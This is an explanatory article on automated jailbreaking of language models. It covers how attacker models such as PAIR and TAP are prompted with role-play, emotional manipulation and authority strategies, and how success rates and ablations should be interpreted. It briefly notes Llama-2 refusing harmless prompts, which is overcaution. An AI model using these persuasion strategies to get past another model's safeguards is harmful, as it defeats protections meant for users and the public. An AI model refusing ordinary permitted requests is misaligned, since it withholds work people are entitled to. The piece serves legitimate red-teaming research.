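# Whether automated jailbreaks find real vulnerabilities or repeat the strategies in the attacker's prompt

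## How does one language model jailbreak another, and what is it told beforehand?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. In automated jailbreaking, a second language model writes a prompt, reads the first model's reply and tries again with a revised version. Researchers use the technique for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to learn where it fails. The second model's operators give it long instructions, which in the best-known systems include kinds of persuasion to try and sample prompts to imitate. When such an attack succeeds, it may be partly because of this advice. How much the advice contributes depends on how the attack works and exactly what the instructions contain.

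### Targets, attackers and judges

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, including harmful text. Developers then use safety training to teach it to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud or malware. This took a lot of human labour for early versions of GPT-4, according to *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023). Experts from various fields wrote prompts by hand to expose the model's failures, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, to make it less likely to comply with harmful requests. Developers often also add a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's message, and a guardrail, which is a separate filter that blocks undesirable output. A jailbreak has to get past whichever of these defences are present.

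An attacker model writes and revises prompts to test the safeguards of a target model. A judge, which can be another language model, a smaller classifier or a person, decides whether the target's response counts as a jailbreak. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), an open benchmark for such attacks, defines the attacker's task as a search problem: given a target T and a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that JUDGE(T(P), G) = True. The definition doesn't restrict the wording of P. A strategy, such as role-play, is more general than a wording, because thousands of different prompts can carry it out.

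The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which, within a stated number of queries to the target, the attack gets at least one response that the judge counts as a jailbreak. A request that succeeds on the ninetieth attempt counts the same as one that succeeds on the first.

It also depends heavily on the judge. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, had three experts label 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time but labeled 16% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, agreed 76% of the time, mislabeling only 7% of the harmless cases but missing 47% of the real jailbreaks. The team still chose Llama Guard because they preferred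 undercounting to overcounting and because anyone can rerun an open model. A judge's accuracy can also vary with the examples. A rule that looks for stock refusal phrases agreed with the experts on 80% of these 100 cases, but on only 56% of the 300 in the JailbreakBench comparison.

### The PAIR loop

That judge was chosen for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack that a group at the University of Pennsylvania published in October 2023 and revised in July 2024. PAIR needs only black-box access, which is the ability to send prompts and read replies, and it has been a standard point of comparison since. One round goes as follows.

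1. The attacker receives its instructions, with the harmful request filled in, and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target receives that prompt and answers it.
3. The judge looks at the prompt and the answer and gives a score.
4. If the score falls short of a jailbreak, the prompt, the answer and the score all go back to the attacker, which writes a new prompt.

The attacker sees the whole history of its attempts, while the target sees only the current prompt. With every prompt, the attacker must also write a short assessment of what went wrong last time and what to change. Chao and colleagues show a run against Gemini-Pro in which the request concerned cheating at slot machines. The attacker's first prompt claimed a research purpose, and Gemini-Pro replied only with advice about responsible gambling. The attacker then wrote that the prompt had been too vague and needed more academic context.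 Its second prompt kept the research pretext but made it more specific, and it succeeded.

PAIR runs many such conversations in parallel. The standard setting is 30 streams of at most 3 rounds each, so each request uses at most 90 queries. The team chose this broad, shallow search after trying deeper ones. In streams of up to 12 rounds, a jailbreak was most likely on the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Past 50 rounds, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. The attacker writes the first query before the target has said anything, so if that query succeeds, whatever made it work was already in the attacker or its instructions.

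### What the instructions contain

Most of the attacker's prompt is the same in every version. This shared text tells the attacker to act as a red-teaming assistant with no ethical or legal constraints, states the harmful request, and gives the words the target's reply should ideally begin with. It also explains a scoring scale from 1 to 10, fixes the output format, and shows what a refusal and a successful reply look like. The rest of the prompt is advice about method, which in the 2024 revision comes in three templates that the team distributes across the parallel streams.

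The logical-appeal template directs the attacker to persuade the target to answer by giving a valid-sounding reason for the question. It includes two complete sample prompts, each with a note on why it is effective. Both open with statements that nobody would dispute and move gradually toward the harmful request. The authority-endorsement template has the same structure, but its strategy is to cite reputable institutions, and its two samples cite news organisations and official bodies. Chao and colleagues took the samples for both templates from earlier research by Zeng and colleagues on persuading language models with techniques that work on people.

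The role-playing template is less restrictive and lets the attacker use any means, including lying and emotional manipulation. It recommends first disguising the sensitive words, then setting up a role-playing scenario, and then using creative approaches that the target hasn't been trained to resist. If one approach keeps failing, the attacker is supposed to try something new. The two samples are fictional scenarios that cast the target as a character under heavy personal or moral pressure. According to the accompanying notes, guilt, empathy or a sense of duty will make the target comply.

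The three templates overlap more than their names suggest. All of them include the same sample self-assessment, which responds to a refusal with a plan to use more emotional deception and obscure the request. An attacker given the logical-appeal template therefore also gets a hint about emotional appeals, so emotional manipulation in its prompts is not evidence that it discovered the tactic itself.

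An earlier version had a single template, which Mehrotra and colleagues reprint because they used it for their own attack. It is nearly the same as the role-playing template just described, with the same permission for emotional manipulation and the same recommended sequence. Its two samples are an emotionally loaded role-play and a word game that swaps forbidden terms for innocent ones. The revision replaced the word game with a second piece of fiction.

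### Four things an attacker can draw on

An attacker in this position has several kinds of help at once, and a success rate lumps them together.

The attacker model's instructions name strategies such as role-play, but a name alone gives little guidance. The model still has to work out what sort of scene might persuade a target that has learned to refuse. The worked examples supply much of that detail. They show how long the prompt should be, where the harmful request goes and how high to raise the stakes, and the attached notes briefly explain why targets give in. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR without the examples, and its success rate against one target fell but stayed well above zero.

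The attacker also gets feedback from the target, so it can see which prompts were flatly refused and which got a partial answer. This is the part of the loop that most resembles probing for a weakness. Feedback can help the attacker carry out a supplied strategy better, as in the slot-machine run, or lead it to try something its instructions never mentioned. The success rate does not show which of these happened.

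The last source is the attacker's own training, which is the hardest to remove. Users were sharing jailbreaks on public forums by the end of 2022, and a website later collected the popular ones, so a model trained on later web text may well have been exposed to many of them. Such a model can produce the standard tricks even if an experimenter deletes every hint from its instructions. The PAIR experiments come closest to testing this by comparing three attackers against the open model Vicuna. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, succeeded on 88% of the requests, Vicuna itself on 78%, and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because its safety training interferes with red-teaming and because open models are easier to hold to the required output format, so the differences may not reflect what the attackers learned about jailbreaks in training.

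### How well PAIR worked

For its main results, the team used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, ten in each of ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation. Mixtral was the attacker and Llama Guard was the judge. The target models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so the figures are only of historical interest.

| Target model | Requests broken | Average queries per success |
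|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | none |

Jailbreaking Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost under three cents. Success rates varied between models, and the researchers credit the lowest ones to extensive safety fine-tuning. They suggest that Llama-2 may also have been so cautious that a single suspicious word could make it refuse a harmless prompt, which would protect it from attacks like this one but make it less useful to ordinary users.

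When a search stops at the first response the judge accepts, even a small false-positive rate could produce false successes over 90 attempts. The Claude-2 result is somewhat reassuring, because Llama Guard accepted none of the up to 9,000 responses to its 100 requests. This suggests the judge very rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a jailbreak. It doesn't show how often the judge wrongly accepts responses that partly comply, which a weaker target produces more often.

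When the three templates were run separately against Vicuna, the role-playing template accounted for 82 of the 88 successes, and the authority endorsement template was typically the least effective. The role-playing strategy may be part of the reason, but its template also lets the attacker use any means it likes, lays out a plan of several steps and encourages it to change course. The other two templates do none of this, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fiction from the effect of freer and fuller instructions.

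### TAP: the same instructions, a better search

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), Mehrotra and colleagues' method, keeps PAIR's earlier instructions but changes how the attacker searches. In each round, the attacker branches by writing four variants of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards variants that have drifted off the original request before they reach the target, then scores the target's responses to the rest. If none is a full jailbreak, the ten best prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with a single variant and no pruning. On 50 requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge, TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% and PAIR on 60%, and TAP used fewer queries (28.8 on average, against 39.6). Against GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests. Its success rate fell to 48% without branching and to 72% without the off-topic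 filter, which also more than doubled the number of queries when removed.

Those margins shrink somewhat under human judgement. When the researchers labelled the GPT-4 responses by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, the success rates were 74% for TAP and 60% for the other attacker. Both attackers worked from the same instructions, so TAP's advantage has to come from its search, which makes it hard to attribute a success rate to the hints alone. This doesn't show that TAP found new strategies, because writing four variants and keeping the best is also an excellent way to find a role-play that happens to work.

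### Attacks with no strategies at all

Another family of attacks has no instructions to copy from. The best-known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It appends a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, to the harmful request, and changes them step by step to make the target more likely to begin a compliant answer. Choosing these changes requires the target's internal weights, so GCG can't directly target closed models such as GPT-4. The resulting strings are usually meaningless to a human reader. The algorithm is given no strategies such as role-play or appeals to authority, and it isn't trained on forum posts. Of the four sources available to PAIR's attacker, GCG has only feedback from the target.

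GCG is a useful contrast because its successful strings cannot be repeating someone's advice. However, it needs far more queries. In a comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG used around 256,000 queries per request and broke Vicuna on 56% of requests, while PAIR needed ten queries per success and reached 88%. A filter that flags improbable text can also easily catch GCG's meaningless strings. GCG's measured success rate varied widely with the test conditions. Against Llama-2, it was 2% on JailbreakBench and 54% on a 50-request subset of AdvBench, an older collection.

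PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG. Part of that difference must come from what PAIR's attacker model already knows about persuasion, and part from what its operators told it. Comparing PAIR with GCG can't show how much each contributes, because GCG uses neither.

### Since 2024

Researchers still use PAIR as a test attack. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) includes it among four attacks on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Newer attackers mostly build on the same loop. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) lists the main additions as more elaborate reasoning between attempts and further training of the attacker. Some designs also let the attacker build its own list of strategies.

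Reasoning models are also capable attackers, even with a simpler setup. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four of them a system prompt and a harmful request, then let each hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. Unlike in PAIR, the target had access to the earlier turns, so the attacker could begin with small talk and escalate. The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a response with the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Results varied widely by target. DeepSeek-V3 gave such a response to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to under 3%. When given the requests directly, without an attacker, no target exceeded about 4%.

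The attackers' instructions again listed strategies. Hagendorff and colleagues sorted the persuasion in the conversations into ten types, with flattery and rapport-building the most common, followed by educational or research framing and then hypothetical scenarios. The attackers' behavior "largely – but not entirely" matched the suggestions in their instructions, and the researchers saw little creativity beyond those suggestions.

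## What exactly is the worry, and what would count as a real vulnerability?

One reader could take the high success rate in Hagendorff and colleagues' study as evidence that the targets are weak, and another as evidence that the researchers gave the attackers good advice. The worry about automated jailbreaks combines three claims, and any of them can be true while another is false:

- The attack needs its supplied strategies. If an experimenter removes them from the attacker's instructions, the attack stops working.
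- The attack finds nothing outside its supplied strategies. Every success is a version of something that the instructions named or illustrated.
- The attack fails once developers patch the supplied strategies, because the attacker has nothing else that works.

An attacker model that learned role-play in training, for instance, may keep using it after an experimenter deletes the strategy hints from its prompt. Its success rate would then hold steady, showing that the attack doesn't need the hints. But role-play may be the only strategy it has, in which case a patch against role-play would stop it completely. An experimenter who only deleted the hints could easily conclude that the model had discovered an attack when it was repeating one it learned in training.

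Starting from supplied strategies may not confine an attacker to them, either. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) packaged existing attack strategies as modules that an attacking agent can choose between and revise. They report that the revisions raised the average success rate by 17.5 percentage points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests. The revisions also produced strategies they consider new, including one that presents a request as an unfinished document.

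### A supplied strategy can expose a real flaw

A target has a real vulnerability when some way of asking gets it to produce material its safeguards should withhold, often enough that others could repeat the result. By this definition, it doesn't matter who thought of the approach. A security tester who breaks into a server with a published exploit has found a real hole in that server, even though someone else devised the exploit.

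Some recorded successes fail the definition for reasons unrelated to hints. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and two other languages and sent them to three small open models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. The team also read one Vicuna response to each of the 50 requests, and 31 of them just translated the request back into English. In other cases, the request may not really be forbidden. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from an earlier benchmark and found only one where complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy.

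If a response passes these checks, the attack may have both found a real vulnerability and repeated a supplied strategy. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that serves as an existence proof, by finding examples of bad behavior, from red-teaming that produces measurements. A single jailbreak is enough for an existence proof, whoever suggested it. A success rate is a measurement, and if the attacker achieved it with three recommended strategies, it is weak evidence about flaws that nobody has listed.

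The success rate can even stay about the same while the range of strategies changes a lot, so the rate alone doesn't show how broad an attack is. The attack in *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of seed strategies and recombines their representations inside a language model to generate new ones, which a second model turns into prompts. With seed lists of 20, 50 and 100 strategies, the average distance between the generated strategies rose from 0.18 to 0.37 to 0.50, on a measure where identical strategies score zero. The success rates against Llama-2-7B were 76%, 79% and 77%.

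### Who needs which answer

Someone estimating the present risk from a model should keep the suggested strategies in the attacker's prompt. Real attackers can read the same papers and forums as researchers, so testing with an attacker that lacks this knowledge would make the model look safer than it is. Chao and colleagues included a rough baseline for what public knowledge alone can achieve, using ten of the most successful templates from a website of human-written jailbreaks. On average, a template worked on 56% of requests to Vicuna, 20% to GPT-3.5 and 3% to GPT-4. PAIR, with its supplied strategies and up to 90 queries, succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4. The comparison is loose, as the researchers acknowledge, because they picked the templates for their success and PAIR had many more attempts. But someone estimating what a determined attacker could do to GPT-4 at the time would have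 used the higher figure, regardless of where the strategies came from.

This question matters a great deal to someone certifying a patched model. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that if developers fine-tune a model against a fixed list of unsafe behaviors, better refusal rates may reflect memorization. The same problem arises with a fixed list of attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper about an attacker model trained at large scale, observes that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in limited training sets and stay vulnerable to adversaries who adapt. The certifier therefore needs to know the residual success rate, which is how often attacks succeed when an attacker starts afresh against the patched model and learns from its responses.

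To show that an attack discovers new strategies, a researcher has to compare the strategies that worked with the ones the attacker was given. The success rate is almost irrelevant, because an attacker that succeeds 5% of the time with an approach nobody had listed has a better claim to discovery than one that succeeds 95% of the time with role-play. Hu and colleagues' comparison of attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, marks the attacks whose instructions include strategies written by people. Those attacks had success rates from 10.0% to 97.5%, while the rest ranged from 12.5% to 99.5%, with the highest rate achieved by the team's own method.

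It can also be unclear what counts as supplied by the researchers. *AutoRed* (2025) argues that attacks which rewrite seed prompts still depend on those seeds, and that this limits the range of attacks they cover. *AutoRISE* (2026) argues that even attackers that build their own library of strategies rely on fixed code, written by researchers, to turn strategies into prompts and combine techniques. Adding strategies to the library doesn't change that code.

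### A small model of success

A little arithmetic shows why these questions come apart. Suppose that on each query the attacker picks strategy s with probability p(s), and that a prompt using s succeeds with probability v(s). The p values describe the attacker's habits, and the v values describe the target's weaknesses, along with the attacker's skill at exploiting them. The chance of success on one query is

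r = Σ p(s) v(s)

and the chance of at least one success within n independent queries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Role-play and logical appeal are the supplied strategies.

| Strategy | Share of attempts, p(s) | Chance of success, v(s) | p(s) × v(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.140 |
| Logical appeal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
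| Total | 1.0 | | 0.165 |

With r = 0.165, the attacker succeeds on about 97% of requests within 20 queries. Role-play accounts for 85% of the successes, logical appeal for 12% and everything else for 3%. The 3% is low partly because the attacker rarely tried anything else, but someone sorting the successful prompts would probably conclude that the target has hardly any weaknesses outside the supplied strategies.

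Now suppose the developers patch role-play and logical appeal completely, so that v is zero for both, and change nothing else. The attacker's success then depends on how much it shifts to other strategies.

| Attacker after the patch | r | Success within 20 queries | Success within 90 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its habits | 0.005 | 10% | 36% |
| Spends half its attempts on everything else | 0.025 | 40% | 90% |
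| Spends all its attempts on everything else | 0.05 | 64% | 99% |

The target is the same in every row. A certifier who ran the rigid attacker for 20 queries would correctly report that the patch had cut the success rate from 97% to 10%, but might mistakenly call the model safe. The same 10% could come from a fully flexible attacker facing a target that is ten times harder to break, with v = 0.005 for everything else. It could even come from a target that never complies, if the judge wrongly accepts one response in 200. So a low residual rate is only informative if the certifier knows how the attacker and the judge behaved.

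Real attackers seem to fall at various points between the rigid and the flexible one. *Red-TTT* (2026) classes PAIR and TAP among attacks that leave the attacker's parameters unchanged while it works on a request, and argues that extra queries rarely help such an attacker if it is unlikely to generate prompts that would work. This contrast favors the paper's own method, which does update the attacker's parameters. PAIR's attacker can still change its approach after a refusal, so it isn't necessarily as rigid as the one in the first row.

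Wallace and colleagues describe something closer to the flexible attacker. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then the attacker moved on to another. This flexibility depended on how the attacker was trained. In preliminary runs with only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies, and the team got more variety by including many defenders that resisted different attacks. In the run with the dips, the attacker was trying to make the defender break a developer's instructions, which isn't quite jailbreaking. Its parameters were also changing throughout, whereas PAIR can adapt to a patched model only through the conversation.

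### What the independence assumption hides

The formula assumes that queries are independent and have the same chance of success. An attacker that learns from refusals will do better on later queries than this predicts, and one that gets stuck repeating itself will do worse. The formula also assumes that every request is equally hard, which is a more serious problem. Suppose r is 0.33 for half of the requests and zero for the other half. The average is still 0.165, but 20 queries now break only 50% of requests, because no number of attempts will break the rest. Any variation between requests makes the true share of broken requests lower than the formula predicts from the average r.

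Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore assume independence only within a request. Each request gets its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, which is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large n, the share of requests that the attack breaks is then approximately

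1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] n^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. In the simple formula the unbroken share shrinks exponentially as n grows. Here it shrinks only as a power of n, and it shrinks slowest when α is small, which means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. With 100 attempts per request as data, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts to within about 2 percentage points on average, against 12 for a simpler baseline. Rankings can also flip as attempts accumulate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try and had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

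*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that even a Beta distribution was too smooth to fit its data. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt, others broke rarely, and a large share never broke in 100 attempts, so the analysis had to add a separate group with a success probability of exactly zero. An experimenter can't be sure which requests belong in that group, since a request with a 1% chance of breaking per attempt would survive 100 attempts 37% of the time. A certifier who sees a residual rate of 10% therefore can't tell from that number alone whether every request occasionally breaks the model or a tenth of them nearly always do.

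Repetition can also produce successes without any strategy. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that the judge accepted. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model, with a different judge. The 83% warrants some caution because the 160 requests come from the same benchmark as the political ones, and the team rated most of the political ones as only borderline violations. But Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in the same model with more clearly harmful requests and an ordinary randomness setting. The model complied with none of their 50 unmodified requests when each was sent once. After 100 repetitions, their stricter judge counted a success on 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at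 roughly 42%.

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and these figures may not hold for current models. But they show that when an attack uses many queries, researchers should compare its success rate with that of simply repeating a prompt the same number of times before they credit any strategy, whether or not the attacker's prompt supplied it. This concern mostly doesn't apply to PAIR's main results. Chao and colleagues set the target models to give their most likely answer each time, so repeating an identical prompt would have gained very little.

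### The case for the worry, and the reply

The best argument for the worry is that an attack optimized only for success rate will favor whatever works, and a strategy that people have already tested and written into the instructions is likely to work early. Liu and colleagues say that PAIR and similar attacks converge on a few well-known patterns, such as role-play, because exploiting a good strategy competes with exploring for new ones. They call this "strategy collapse." Hu and colleagues make the same point, that an attacker can maximize its success rate with one highly effective strategy but lose diversity. Liu and colleagues observed this trade-off when they refined their generated strategies with an algorithm that mutates prompts and keeps the effective ones, which raised the success rate and reduced diversity.

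Developers may then train the target on the prompts that such an attack produced and test it again with the same attack. The success rate falls, as it did from 97% to 10% in the example above. Each step is reasonable, but the attack and the patch came from the same short list of strategies, so the second test was unlikely to reveal vulnerabilities to strategies that weren't on the list.

But human attackers also start from known tricks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which reports a human red-teaming competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, describes people writing or editing prompts using reframing, role-play or obfuscation, then adapting to the results. According to the paper, human attackers are often the most effective adversaries. Nobody dismisses a human tester's jailbreak because role-play is an old idea, and it would be odd to hold a language model to a higher standard.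 The comparison only helps automated attackers to the extent that they adapt as people do, though, which is the point in doubt. Even Wallace and colleagues, whose trained attacker found more successful attacks than human red-teamers in their test, note that people may find whole classes of attack that it misses.

Worked examples may also teach format more than content. PAIR's examples show the attacker both how to lay out its answer and what a persuasive prompt looks like, and an attacker that gets the layout wrong can't attack at all. If the attacker's success rate falls without the examples, an experimenter can't tell whether it was missing the layout or the persuasive content.

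Liu and colleagues' results suggest that carrying out a strategy well takes skill beyond knowing the strategy. They gave a model a named strategy and had it write the prompt. Against Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 30% of requests with no examples, 41% with several examples of successful prompts, and 77% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for prompts that worked. Against Gemini-2.5-Pro, the figures were 60%, 66% and 89%. The model had a named strategy in every case, so the strategy alone can't explain these differences, and examples helped less than reinforcement learning did. Some of the gain from the examples could still have come from the model copying their content.

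This is a good answer to the claim that a success with hints is fake, but a much weaker answer to the claim that a patch would stop the attack. In the model above, skill raises v(s) for the strategies that the attacker already uses, and a complete patch sets those values to zero. An attacker that can only use role-play will fail once role-play stops working on the target, however skilled it is.

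## What happens when the examples are taken out of the attacker's prompt?

An attacker that can only copy its instructions should fail without the worked examples. PAIR and TAP both tested this by removing them. PAIR lost about a fifth of its successes and TAP lost almost none. But both attackers apparently still had instructions that named strategies, so the experiments measure how much the examples help, not whether the attacker needs advice at all.

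### PAIR with parts of its prompt removed

Chao and colleagues tested Mixtral as the attacker against Vicuna, removing one part of the attacker's instructions at a time. One version left out the sample attack prompts, and another kept them but did not require the attacker to write a self-assessment before each new attempt.

| Attacker's instructions | Requests broken | Queries per success | Queries per success, counting failed requests |
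|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93% | 13.0 | 20 |
| No worked examples | 76% | 14.0 | 42 |
| No self-assessment | 87% | 14.7 | 28 |

The examples roughly halved the number of queries PAIR needed per jailbreak, as the last column shows by including queries used on failed requests. Each failure used all 90 of the queries allowed for a request, and removing the examples raised the number of failures from 7 to 24. The researchers call the drop without examples modest. The third column seems to support them, since a success took only one more query on average, but that average leaves out the failed requests.

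The examples seem to have helped PAIR break some of the harder requests, but they did little to speed up the easy ones. If every request were equally hard, an attack that breaks 93% of them within 90 queries would average about 28 queries per success, and one that breaks 76% would average about 35. PAIR averaged 13 with the examples and 14 without them, so many requests must have broken quickly either way, while others remained unbroken after all 90 queries.

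Chao and colleagues also report, as an anecdotal observation, that the attacker's prompts were more direct without the examples and tended to lack creativity. A direct prompt is often enough for Vicuna, the easiest of the seven targets in their main comparison, but would probably do worse against a model with stronger safety training. The 17-point drop may therefore understate how much the examples would matter against a harder target.

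The baseline here is 93%, but PAIR scored 88% in the main results with the same attacker and target. The attacker samples its prompts at random, so a gap of five requests in 100 could easily be chance. Still, removing the examples lowered the score by 17 points measured from 93%, but by only 12 measured from 88%.

Either figure is larger than the loss from dropping the two strategy templates other than role-playing. Role-playing accounted for 82 of the 88 jailbreaks in the main results, so dropping the other two would have lost at most six. The comparison is loose because role-playing's instructions were freer, but it suggests that showing the attacker a good role-play helped at least as much as describing two more strategies to it.

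Refinement seems to have mattered less. Removing the self-assessment, where the attacker interprets the target's last reply, lowered the success rate by six points, which could be chance. The attacker could still see the earlier replies and scores, so this did not test an attacker without feedback. But PAIR tends to succeed on the first or second query, which also suggests that refinement mattered less. Against Vicuna, most of what made the attack work was probably there from the start, either in the instructions or in Mixtral.

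It isn't entirely clear how much text the researchers deleted. They describe it in one place as examples of adversarial prompts and in another as response examples. If they deleted only the sample attack prompts, the attacker's prompt still included the sample self-assessment, with its suggestion to use more emotional deception.

### TAP with a simpler prompt

Mehrotra and colleagues say that TAP, unlike an earlier attack, doesn't need to start from jailbreaks already known to work, but its standard instructions contain two sample attack prompts. In an appendix, they tested a simpler prompt without the detailed examples, using Vicuna as the attacker, GPT-4-Turbo as the target and GPT-4 as the judge. They report that it did almost as well as the original.

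| Attack on GPT-4-Turbo | Requests broken | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, full prompt | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP, simpler prompt | 82% | 35.0 |
| TAP, full prompt, no branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR, full prompt | 44% | 47.1 |

With 50 requests, 84% is 42 successes and 82% is 41, so the attacker succeeded on one fewer request with the simpler prompt. It also needed over 50% more queries. TAP has more room for extra queries than PAIR. At its default settings, TAP can write up to 340 prompts (4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight), although it discards some before they reach the target. PAIR stops at 90. A less efficient attacker may still break the same requests if it has enough attempts left, and then the loss appears in the query count instead of the success rate.

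Branching mattered far more than the examples. Without branching, the success rate dropped to 48%, even though the researchers ran the attack 40 times on each request and counted a success if any run worked. TAP with the simpler prompt also did much better than PAIR with the full one. Trying several variants and keeping the best seems to have made up for most of the loss from removing the examples.

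### How certain are these differences?

A success rate measured on 50 or 100 requests is imprecise, and the difference between two such rates is more so. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n requests, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

| What changed | Requests | Drop in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR: examples removed | 100 | 17 points | 7 to 27 |
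| PAIR: self-assessment removed | 100 | 6 points | −2 to 14 |
| TAP: simpler prompt | 50 | 2 points | −13 to 17 |
| TAP: branching removed | 50 | 36 points | 19 to 53 |

The formula assumes that the two runs used different requests. They used the same ones, so comparing the runs request by request would probably give somewhat narrower intervals, but that requires the individual results.

PAIR's examples almost certainly helped, but the effect could be small or quite large. The TAP data are compatible with its examples making no difference or helping nearly as much as PAIR's. The drop was 17 points for PAIR and 2 for TAP, but that 15-point difference has a margin of about 18 points either way, so the two experiments don't clearly disagree.

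The judge adds further uncertainty to the TAP result. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled GPT-4-Turbo's responses by hand, TAP's success rate with the full prompt was 76%, rather than the judge's 84%. That is a net change of four requests, while the results for the two prompts differed by only one request.

### A strategy's name is also a hint

Even a precise version of either experiment would not show whether the attacker needs to be told its strategies. Without the sample prompts, PAIR's instructions still present logical appeal, authority endorsement or role-playing as the approach to take. Outside its examples, TAP's full prompt recommends role-play and permits emotional manipulation, so deleting only the examples would leave both in the prompt.

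An attacker given a strategy's name without a worked example has to work out how to turn "role-play" into a convincing scene, but it doesn't have to come up with the idea of role-play unless the name is deleted too. An attacker that was good at carrying out named strategies but poor at thinking of them would do well in both of these experiments, even though it depended entirely on its operators for ideas.

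The examples also have to be removed before the strategy names. Removing only the names would test very little, because a sample prompt that casts the target as a character still shows the attacker a role-play, even if the word never appears. A fair comparison would start with the full prompt, then remove the examples, then remove every mention of a strategy, including those in the format instructions and the sample self-assessments. PAIR's experiment removes only the examples, and TAP's apparently does the same. A separate line of research studies attackers that get no strategies at all.

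The examples also help the attacker format its prompts. To control for this, an experimenter could replace them with samples of the same length and layout that contain no persuasive strategy. If success stayed at 93%, the examples had mainly helped with formatting. If it fell to 76%, their persuasive content was responsible. Neither team reports such a control, so some of PAIR's 17-point drop may come from poor formatting rather than weaker strategies.

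Researchers disagree about how much help these attackers get. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes PAIR and TAP as usually providing little or no human guidance. That description is hard to reconcile with attacker instructions that recommend a sequence of strategies and explain why the sample prompts work.

### Adding suggestions instead of removing them

Another way to measure the effect of hints is to give the attacker more of them. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave six existing attacks a few suggested scenarios, such as presenting the request as a software bug that needs diagnosing. Each attack otherwise kept its usual method. The six included PAIR, TAP, X-Teaming (which plans a conversation over several turns) and AutoDAN-Turbo (which builds its own collection of strategies).

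The team derived its scenarios from the inner workings of three small open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate concepts, and strengthened one concept at a time to see whether the model became less likely to refuse. A language model then turned the concepts with the largest effect into descriptions of scenarios. The attacker chose the few that best suited the request from a list of these descriptions. As a control, the researchers repeated the attacks with scenarios that a language model had simply made up.

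Against Llama-3.1-8B, the derived scenarios raised the average success rate on one benchmark by 18.2 points. Made-up scenarios raised it by 12.9 points, so most of the gain came from having extra suggestions of any kind. DeepInception, an attack with a fixed fictional template, gained 51 points, which raised the average substantially. Across the four attacks in which a model writes the prompts freely, the average gain was 9.7 points with derived scenarios and 4.5 with made-up ones.

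The picture is quite different for targets with stronger safeguards. The next table gives the success rates against three commercial models.

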